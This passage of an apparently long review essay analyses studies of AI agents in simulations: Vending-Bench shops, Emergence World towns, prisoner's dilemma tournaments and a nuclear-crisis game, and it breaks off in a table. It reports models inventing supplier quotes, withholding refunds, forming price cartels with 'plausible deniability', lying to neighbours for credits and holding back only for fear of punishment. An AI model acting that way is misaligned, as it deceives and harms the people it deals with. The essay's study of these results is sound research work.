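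The poor performance makes the improvement in honesty harder to interpret. An agent that accepts the first price it is offered has no need to invent a rival quote. Separating restraint from weak bargaining would require measuring how often each model asked for a discount and what share of those requests contained a lie. The price cartels are easier to interpret because Opus 4.8 received invitations to collude and sometimes accepted.

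In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In another, it declined to coordinate prices because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 usually held back for fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The two motives could produce the same behaviour under close supervision, but a model deterred only by punishment should behave worse once it learns that management never acts. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a motive, so an experiment that varied the chance of punishment would be a better test.

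### Fable 5 and the cartels

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two weeks later, covers another Claude model. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it started every price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations but GPT-5.5 never did, unlike in the earlier round.

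Five games is a small sample, but Andon Labs also had evidence from other business simulations that it uses internally. In those simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). This evidence is suggestive, and the Arena games strengthen it because they show a difference in the same direction.

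Fable 5 may have colluded more partly because it communicated more. It sent rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordinating prices was more than twice as high, so it sent at least a dozen times as many emails on that subject. Greater sociability could explain the larger number of emails, but not the larger share about coordinating prices.

Fable 5 also recognised what it was doing, so ignorance of the rule does not explain its conduct. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

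### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Andon Labs ran it in six Arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Press accounts often confuse Opus 5's solo and Arena scores. TechRepublic, for example, gives $11,182 as its balance in competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure on its leaderboard for agents running alone. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 set the solo record by beating Opus 4.7 by $245, which is less than the published margins on the two models' scores ($2,094 and $1,181).

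Agreements in the Arena tend to collapse because a seller can make more money by breaking them, as one of Sol's schemes shows. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) reproduces. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers split sales of 300 bottles equally at $2.15, each makes 100 × $0.65, or $65. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes all the sales makes 300 × $0.64, or $192, if its stock lasts and nobody responds.

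Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because the move was competitive, not fraudulent. It then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol had broken the agreement first, but it complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification, according to Сизов.

TechRepublic reports that, across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made. An agent that breaks 11 of 40 agreements is more reliable than one that breaks its only agreement. Broken truces are also an odd measure of misconduct when the truce is a price cartel. An agent that breaks such a truce fails to keep its word to its rivals, but it would do more harm to the public by keeping prices high.

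Refunds are a clearer measure. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six games, while Sol refunded $655. This cost Sol about $109 per game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, so it hardly affected Sol's chances of winning. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty. It also fabricated bids from competing suppliers and proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, but later proposed similar arrangements.

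### Mixed results in the September round

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes six solo runs of each model and four Arena games between them. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. The second condition may be harder to apply to OpenAI's models, since the company has withheld the raw reasoning of several of them.

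Some of Claude Opus 5.5's lies were about its deals with other suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous prices. It also said that the earlier arrangement had lasted months, when it had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price.

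Opus 5.5 no longer colluded. It considered and rejected price agreements about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude either, but both lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals, refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that it should conceal duplicate shipments.

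GPT-6 Astra also earned the most when running the business alone, averaging $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Opus 5.5 made $9,235. A successful lie can lower the price of an order, as Opus 5.5's false quote did, but differences in business skill between the models affected earnings much more than dishonesty visibly did.

### Andon Labs' findings and Anthropic's audit

Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 was favourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* that it was the company's most aligned model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Within a week, Andon Labs published its account of invented bids and broken truces.

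A model can have a low overall deception rate and still lie often in one kind of situation. If competitive business made up 2 percent of an audit's scenarios, a model that lied in every one of them and nowhere else would have a deception rate of 2 percent. Anthropic's claim was also relative, so it did not imply that Opus 5 never deceives. Anthropic has found similar problems itself. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), its experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion and sabotage, as well as failures of coordination.

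The rankings of the models are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) treats Opus 4.8 as the predecessor of Opus 5, so the "recent models" presumably include it. If so, Opus 5 was less deceptive than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's tests. Opus 5 was more deceptive on Vending-Bench, where Andon Labs found that it fabricated bids and had found no such lies by Opus 4.8. The ranking would then depend on the task, and neither result could stand for honesty in general. Opus 4.8's weakness as a negotiator could account for part of the reversal.

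The instruction to maximise profit could also contribute. An agent told that only its balance counts may conclude that its employer does not care about refunds. But the instruction cannot explain why GPT-5.5 paid every customer and Opus 4.7 paid none. There is some evidence that clearer instructions would help. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI models that manage other AI models, an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, according to TechRepublic.

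### Does belief in a simulation explain the misconduct?

Another explanation, from Andon Labs, is that the models often know the business is not real. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" when it planned, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". On this account, a model that recognises it is in a simulation infers that its actions cannot hurt a real person, and can then justify conduct it would otherwise call wrong. If so, its record on Vending-Bench exaggerates how badly it would treat real customers.

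However, simulation awareness sometimes encourages good behaviour. Andon Labs noted that Opus 4.8 also wondered what punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed, which gave it a reason to behave.

Fable 5's refusals also count against the argument. It would not commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it, although simulated fraud harms nobody either. If believing that nothing was real had removed its scruples, it should have removed this one too. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence, since a quiet price agreement is harder to spot than outright fraud. Another possibility is that training covered insurance fraud, a familiar crime, more thoroughly than misleading a soft-drink wholesaler.

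A model might lie because it believes the setting is simulated, or it might decide to lie first and then use the simulation as an excuse. Both would leave similar reasoning in the trajectory, so counting how often misconduct and talk of simulations occur together cannot show whether the belief causes the misconduct.

Researchers could test whether agents lie mainly because they believe the business is simulated or because of the instruction they receive. They could run the same business in two versions, one that says it is a simulation and one with realistic correspondence and no such clue. In each version, half of the agents would receive the present instruction, and half would be told to maximise profit while dealing honestly and obeying the law. If belief in a simulation is the main cause, lies should be much less common in the realistic version under either instruction. If the instruction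 is the main cause, lies should be less common under the stricter wording in both versions. The researchers would also need to ask the agents afterwards how likely they thought it was that the business was real, because a capable model may recognise even a realistic simulation.

The audit has the same problem, since its scenarios are artificial too. A model could be honest in the audit because it believes that the examiners are scoring honesty, and dishonest in the vending business because it is told that only money counts. Both results would then come from a single tendency to do whatever appears to earn the best score. Real businesses provide a partial check, and Claude's best-known failing in a real vending shop was excessive generosity to customers. But that shop used an older model and its customers pressed for discounts, so it differed from the simulation in other ways besides being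 real.

Even if the argument is correct, it should give an operator only limited reassurance, because a model that behaves well only when it believes people can be hurt will misbehave in a real shop that it mistakes for a test.

### A trait of the version, the family or the task

The table brings together conduct towards suppliers and customers, which is possible in any run, and price agreements, which need a rival.

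| Model | Suppliers and customers | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Invented quotes, withheld refunds | Organised cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | Accurate quotes, paid all refunds | Joined some, but none in five later games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No lies found | Joined some |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a quote | Started every cartel in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
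| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds over six games | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented quotes, refused refunds | Rejected them about thirty times |
| GPT-6 Sol | Invented a quote, kept unpaid goods | None |
| Grok 4.7 | Invented quotes, refused most refunds | None |

Particular versions seem to have recurring habits on this task. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered cartels and rejected them thirty times. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, but a lack of partners alone would not explain these refusals. The number of games is still small, and Andon Labs selected the published examples from very long trajectories.

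Here too, a model's family predicts its behaviour poorly. Within about eight months, successive Claude models organised cartels, joined them less often, started them again and finally refused them. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model to lie to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, did not lie at all.

A model can also do well in one column of the table and badly in another. GPT-5.5 told suppliers the truth but joined cartels, and Opus 5.5 did the reverse. "Rule-following" is an imprecise name for what the table records. The profit instruction did not forbid collusion or false quotes, so the agents were mostly breaking laws and ordinary standards of honesty that nobody had mentioned. An agent that ignores an unstated standard may still obey an explicit rule, and Vending-Bench gives little evidence about how these models treat explicit rules.

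It remains mostly untested whether any of these habits extends beyond vending machines. The best evidence that one does is that Fable 5 tended to form more cartels than Opus 4.8 both in the Arena and in Andon Labs' other business simulations. But those simulations also reward profit, and the contrast between Anthropic's audit and Vending-Bench suggests that the ranking of two models can change when the goal changes. In a simulation where survival mattered more than a bank balance, Claude agents formed a society with no recorded crime.

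## Rule-following and survival in simulated societies

That society was one of five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran in parallel. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup, in which ten agents live in each town for 15 days with roles and needs but no common task. Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two or three agents on each of the four models. The agents could steal and commit arson, and their instructions called these acts crimes, so the results, unlike those from the vending business, are evidence about how the models treat explicit rules.

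### The town and its rules

The town has more than 40 places, and agents act through more than 120 tools. Many tools work in only one place, such as the voting tool at the town hall. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

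Agents also make the laws. A proposal can add to the constitution, create a tool or remove an agent from the town, and it passes with the support of 70 percent of all agents. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes.

According to Akkil and colleagues, agents encountered the prohibitions in the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. The published texts are less firm than this suggests. The constitution's five founding articles do not mention violence, theft or arson. The prompt calls violence criminal while listing punches as a way to restore "influence", another of the agent's needs. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime but then reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent with a grudge could read as permission.

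Offenders also faced no official penalty. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuild the town from the published material and point out that complaints to the police station had no effect. Emergence AI did this deliberately to see whether agents would follow rules that nobody enforced.

Every world had the same ten characters, and some of their roles encouraged trouble. Anchor was officially a conflict mediator, but the prompt told it to "manufacture productive conflict" by means that included physical confrontations. The prompt told Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, to take what it could, and told Lovely to preserve the town's history and act as its conscience.

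### Five different outcomes

Akkil and colleagues used eleven indicators covering survival, crimes, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, additions to the constitution, "soft" violations such as lies, and newly created tools. The crime indicator counts only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The crime totals in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study.

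| World | Survivors | Crimes | Share of votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (extinct within four days) | 183 | 55–85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (extinct within seven days) | 2 | No votes cast | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Near 55% | 15 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. On the first day they passed a tax on inactivity and a rule requiring public research claims to be testable. The prompt had told agents not to vote for everything, and Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping.

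However, the 98 percent figure may exaggerate their agreement. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's. If voting closed at that point, up to three opponents never got to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation. Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* wrongly reports that 98 percent of proposals passed. The figure corresponds to about 325 votes in favour, enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals, or 93 percent, at six votes each.

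### Crimes per day and causes of death

Gemini's and Grok's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was almost four times as high, at 683 crimes to Grok's 183, because its agents had 15 days and Grok's had only about four. The shares of actions that broke a rule are similar too, at 5.3 percent for Gemini and 4.6 percent for Grok.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply until about the eleventh day and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or the population may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, as Emergence AI notes.

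GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes partly because they did little overall. Only 23.5 percent of the buildings had visits from at least three agents, compared with 88.2 percent in the Claude world. But the agents broke rules in only 0.4 percent of their actions, less than a tenth of the rate for Grok or Gemini, so inactivity does not explain the whole difference.

Agents in this town cannot die from a punch. They die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that Grok's agents in the original town appeared to have died from lack of energy. In the researchers' own version of the town, agents kept working but stopped recharging, and died with unspent credits. The researchers saw the same pattern in the original logs. Crime may still have contributed, since a thief can take the credits that a victim needs for recharging.

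Dying with credits left looks more like poor planning than risk-seeking. The same is probably true of GPT-5-mini, whose agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, according to Emergence AI. Researchers could tell the agents to recharge whenever their energy fell below half, to check whether they were able to manage it. Whatever the result, it would not show that GPT-5-mini is "peaceful" or "self-destructive".

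Emergence AI reports that an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. A count of survivors does not distinguish this deliberate death from one caused by forgetting to recharge.

### Lies in the world without crime

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. To measure deception, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible lies. They then checked the flags against records such as the credit ledger. In the typical confirmed case, an agent told others it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for a credit, but the ledger showed it still had some.

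Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude world. The mixed world had 12 confirmed deceptions of all kinds, Gemini's had five, Grok's had four and GPT-5-mini's had none. The Claude total leaves out 11 flags from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. They leave open whether such declared experiments should count as violations.

These numbers are weak evidence that Claude lies more than the other models. An agent that made one false plea to five neighbours was counted as lying five times, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Claude's 18 lies in 15 days average 1.2 a day, compared with one a day for Grok, which told four lies in four days. Lies about credits are also unusually easy to confirm. Eight of the 16 flags in the Gemini world concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute, and the model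 that flagged lies is from the same family as the agents in that world, so it may have missed some of their lies.

Still, the result shows that an agent can obey the rules against theft and violence while deceiving its neighbours for money, much as several Claude models deceived suppliers in the vending business. It is unclear whether the lies to neighbours broke a rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts when they describe the set-up, but they define soft violations as acts that break no explicit prohibition.

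The lying did not carry over to the mixed world, where none of the confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent. The classifier had flagged Claude agents four times, but each time the agent had made a genuine offer of credits for a vote. Akkil and colleagues count this as vote-buying, a separate soft violation. Such offers were common elsewhere too, with about 25 in the Grok world alone, but only two vote purchases went through in all five worlds. Counting offers as corruption would therefore greatly overstate how much occurred.

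### The same models among different neighbours

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules among copies of itself and in the mixed world. The table gives the share of actions that were violations.

| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

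They call the changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They therefore argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the other agents and the environment, and that testing one model in isolation cannot certify safety. They recommend testing models in the kinds of mixed population where people will use them.

The evidence for Claude is a single episode. Kade, one of two Claude agents in the mixed world, had the role of risk researcher. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had been burning buildings since the fourth day, and by the tenth day it had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade then intimidated Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. Emergence AI describes this more broadly, saying that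 Claude-based agents adopted coercive tactics and may have learned unsafe norms from their peers.

Kade may have been disposed in both worlds to retaliate if another agent repeatedly destroyed its home. Nobody in the Claude world set fire to anything, so nothing there would have triggered this retaliation, and the difference in Kade's conduct need not be drift. This would be one of Mischel's if–then patterns. Similarly, models at the mixed poker tables may have kept the same policy and faced different bets.

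Chance could also explain why Kade did not retaliate in the Claude world. Kade retaliated in one episode over 4,122 actions. At that rate, Kade's 1,826 actions in the Claude world would include about 0.44 episodes on average, and the probability of none is about 64 percent. To show that Claude agents learn bad norms, researchers would need to find them attacking agents that had done them no harm, or continuing to steal after moving to a peaceful town.

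Grok's change is much larger, from 4.6 to 0.4 percent. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding population, but Grok's roles changed as well as its neighbours. In its own world, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor and Flora, who took part in the first fights. In the mixed world it played only three, and Gemini played Anchor and Flora. Some of the drop may therefore come from taking Grok out of the more combative roles. A fairer comparison would follow the same three characters in both worlds.

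Even so, the models' ranking partly held when the population changed. Gemini had the highest rate and Claude the lowest in both settings, and only Grok and GPT-5-mini swapped places. With four models, two random orders would agree at least this well one time in six, so the agreement is suggestive at best. Rates also varied widely between agents running on the same model. Among the Gemini agents, Flora broke rules in 7.8 percent of its actions, Mira in 3.1 percent and Anchor in 0.6 percent.

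The crime figures for the mixed world are uncertain. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes, but the breakdown by agent adds up to 237, of which Flora and Mira committed 216. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, but Akkil and colleagues elsewhere give 56. Kade's three violations include an act of intimidation, which the crime indicator is not supposed to count. Errors of this size would not change the finding that two agents committed most of the crime, but they matter for Claude because the evidence about it consists of three acts.

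### From a society to a personality

Akkil and colleagues say they did not design the study to rank models for deployment and make no statistical claims about such rankings. Emergence AI likewise says it makes no causal claims about the models. Press accounts ranked the models anyway, and Angelo (2026) did so in a headline, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. An AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), says that Claude and Gemini both maintained order, although the Gemini world had the most crimes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personality traits.

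Ten agents in one town provide less evidence about a model than ten separate tests would. Within 90 minutes of the start of the Grok world, Blackbox had punched Anchor, Anchor had punched back, and Flora had stolen from Anchor and received a threat in return. One early punch can therefore raise the crime count of several agents. If the conduct of agents in the same world correlates at ρ, then n agents are worth about

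n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. At a correlation of 1, the whole town counts as a single observation.

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and published one representative run per world. It reported that the other runs had the same broad outcome with different numbers. This makes it unlikely that the contrast between the Claude and Gemini worlds was due to chance, but it does not show how much the numbers varied.

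Simulations by Hyland-Wood and colleagues give some indication of how much results vary between runs with the same rules. They used a newer Grok model without reasoning, because xAI had retired the original model, and shortened the simulation to two or three days. In three runs with identical rules and no enforcement, crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from two to seven. In five later runs with a different fixed set of rules, crimes ranged from 2 to 123. Their town differs from Emergence World in many details, so these ranges may not apply to the original. But if crime counts in Emergence World vary even half as much, it is partly luck that Grok and Gemini both had 46 crimes a day.

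The role could matter as much as the model. In the rebuilt town, every agent ran on the same Grok model, but Anchor, a character instructed to provoke conflict, committed 827 of 917 crimes in one study and 233 of 272 in the next. The other nine characters seldom broke the law, so calling this Grok model "violent" would misdescribe most of its agents. An agent told to confront people but forbidden to hit them has to disobey one instruction or the other. Its choice shows which instruction it gave more weight, and it may have treated the whole matter as a game.

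The role doesn't fully explain the violations either, because Anchor committed only three recorded violations when it ran on Gemini in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade broke rules in 3.6 percent of its actions in the Grok world and 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. But Kade's neighbours also differed between those two worlds. Kade committed no violations in the all-Claude world, which supports the claim a little better, though its neighbours were different there too.

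The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Akkil and colleagues used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and the Grok agents ran on a version without reasoning. They describe the four models as matched in cost tier, but Claude Sonnet is not the smallest model in its family. Some of the differences between the models may therefore reflect ability, particularly in survival, which depends on remembering to recharge. The prompt also told each agent which model powered its "brain", so an agent that had learned during training that Grok is supposed to be rebellious could have acted the part.

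A better test would rotate the models through the roles, with each model playing Anchor in some runs and Lovely in others, and run many separate towns for each arrangement. To test for drift, researchers could keep one agent's model and role fixed and replace only its neighbours. They could also vary whether anyone attacked that agent, which would distinguish adopting the habits of a violent town from retaliating.

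## Cooperation, trust and escalation in dealings with other players

It is hard to tell a peaceful agent in a simulated town from one that nobody has provoked. Games with fixed moves make the difference easier to see, because researchers can record how an agent responds each time another player helps or harms it. In simulated shops, customers put a different kind of pressure on the agent by simply asking for things. Researchers can use results from both settings to check whether the Big Five word "agreeable" describes one tendency in a language model or several.

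### Four parts of agreeableness

For an agent, agreeableness could mean cooperating before the other party has earned it, or forgiving, by resuming cooperation after the other party has broken it. It could also mean trusting strangers to behave well or tell the truth, or giving in to requests that conflict with the agent's task.

An agent can have one of these tendencies without the others. It might cooperate with everyone at first but never forgive a betrayal. Another might refuse every request for a discount but believe a forged letter in which the shop's owner orders one. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when agents keep to a price cartel at their customers' expense.

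### When cooperation pays

After the questionnaire, Sakai and colleagues' models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players move at the same time. With the usual payoffs, each player scores 3 if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector scores 5 (the temptation, T) and the other scores 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

Although defecting scores more in any single round, repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can punish a defection later. Suppose that the match continues after each round with probability δ, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

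R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who always defects scores T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperating with an opponent that retaliates permanently is worthwhile if the probability δ that the match continues after each round is at least 1/2. A forgiving opponent deters defection less. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it resumes cooperation as soon as the other player does. A player can exploit it every second round, which scores higher than steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3.

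### Strategic fingerprints

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) summarises a player's style as a *strategic fingerprint*, the probabilities that the player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The player's own move is written first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

Suppose an agent plays C, C, D, D, C, C while its opponent plays C, D, D, C, C, C. The agent cooperates both times after mutual cooperation (CC), in rounds 2 and 6, so its probability of cooperating after CC is 2/2, or 1. It defects after its one CD, cooperates after its one DC and defects after its one DD, which gives probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. The fingerprint 1, 0, 1, 0 is that of tit-for-tat. A real estimate needs many more rounds.

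Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, in which the models made 31,949 moves. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played against ten simple programs in two of the tournaments, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash took their place in four. In the last, the newer models played against Claude 3 Haiku and two of the programs. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase high-scoring players gained copies while low-scoring ones lost them. Matches lasted at most 30 rounds and had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). The prompt included this chance and an instruction to maximise total score.

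When δ was 0.9, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 percent of its moves and GPT-4o-mini in 88 percent. At 0.75, the rates were 77 and 87 percent. At 0.25, where the threat of permanent retaliation is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile, Gemini's rate fell to 2 percent and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 96 percent. GPT-4o-mini had been eliminated by the third phase of that tournament, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

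The table shows the fingerprints from the last tournament, where δ was 0.9, with tit-for-tat for comparison.

| Player | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
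| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three models behave almost identically while both sides cooperate, but differ once one side has defected. If one copy of Claude 3 Haiku exploits another, the chance that both cooperate in the next round is about 0.626 × 0.647, or 41 percent. The chance is 15 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 1.4 percent for Gemini. By comparison, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other until the match ended.

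### How far the labels go

The evidence from this game consistently suggests that Gemini is the more punitive model. It cooperated less than its OpenAI counterpart in all seven tournaments, and the newer Gemini model forgave less than GPT-4o-mini in every tournament they both entered. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and, as The Decoder pointed out, the models were relatively small and some were already old.

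"Cooperative" describes GPT-4o-mini less precisely, because it was willing to cooperate first but was not especially forgiving. In the tournaments against ten programs, it usually retaliated after being exploited, cooperating in the next round only 16 to 23 percent of the time. Even when δ was 0.25, it retaliated in five of the six cases where the match continued. Its high rate of cooperation at that setting mostly reflects its first moves, since three in four matches ended after one round.

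A model's fingerprint also depends on its opponents. With δ at 0.9, GPT-4o-mini's chance of forgiving rose from 0.155 against the programs to 0.473 in the tournament with three language models. The measure is based only on the previous round, so it doesn't distinguish a friendly partner's first defection from a hostile partner's tenth.

Gemini defected when the match had only a 25 percent chance of continuing after each round. This is weak evidence of ruthlessness, because defecting was also the sensible choice for a player told to maximise its score. GPT-4o-mini may have cooperated out of goodwill or because it failed to weigh the odds. In one written explanation it noted the 75 percent chance of ending, then argued for cooperating to build trust in case the match went on. Telling it to ignore the other player's interests would help to show which reason applied. The players did not know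 which round would be the last, although 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes how the models acted as the final round approached. The chance of a match ending after each round was fixed within each tournament and varied only between tournaments.

Other experiments suggest that these labels may not apply to whole model families. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found in *Nicer than Humans* that Llama 2 was more cooperative than people, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post on about 10,000 games between more than 100 models, reports that larger models in a series defect less than smaller ones. A difference between two small models may therefore not hold between larger models from the same two series.

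### Have the models just read about the game?

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most studied games in social science, so the models were almost certainly trained on text about it. A model might cooperate because it learned in training that tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Its moves would then be poor evidence of how it treats partners in an unfamiliar setting.

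Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that the models know this literature, but argue that the models could not have relied on memorisation in matches with random endings, unpredictable programs and other language models. Those conditions rule out copying whole matches from memory, but the models could still have applied a remembered rule, such as cooperating first when the match is likely to be long. In one explanation, Gemini named tit-for-tat and called it highly effective.

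In the same explanation, Gemini mistakenly assumed that a match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, rather than 1.33. Because of this mistake it cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the choice. In another match, Gemini worked out that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, and defected against it.

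The models played differently although they had presumably read the same books. For personality research, this is the best reply to the objection that they were only repeating what they had read, because shared knowledge cannot explain a difference unless one model remembers or applies it better. But the difference might not persist in a game the models did not recognise. Researchers could test this by presenting the same payoffs in a story about two farmers who share a well, without naming the game.

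### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put newer models in a much messier conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

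The players had 30 options, from surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a numerical value but showed the players only verbal descriptions. Nuclear alerts and shows of force began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850, while full strategic nuclear war was 1,000. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules rewarded escalation, as the vending simulation rewarded profit.

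The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances (counting both sides when it played itself) in which it reached each level.

| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
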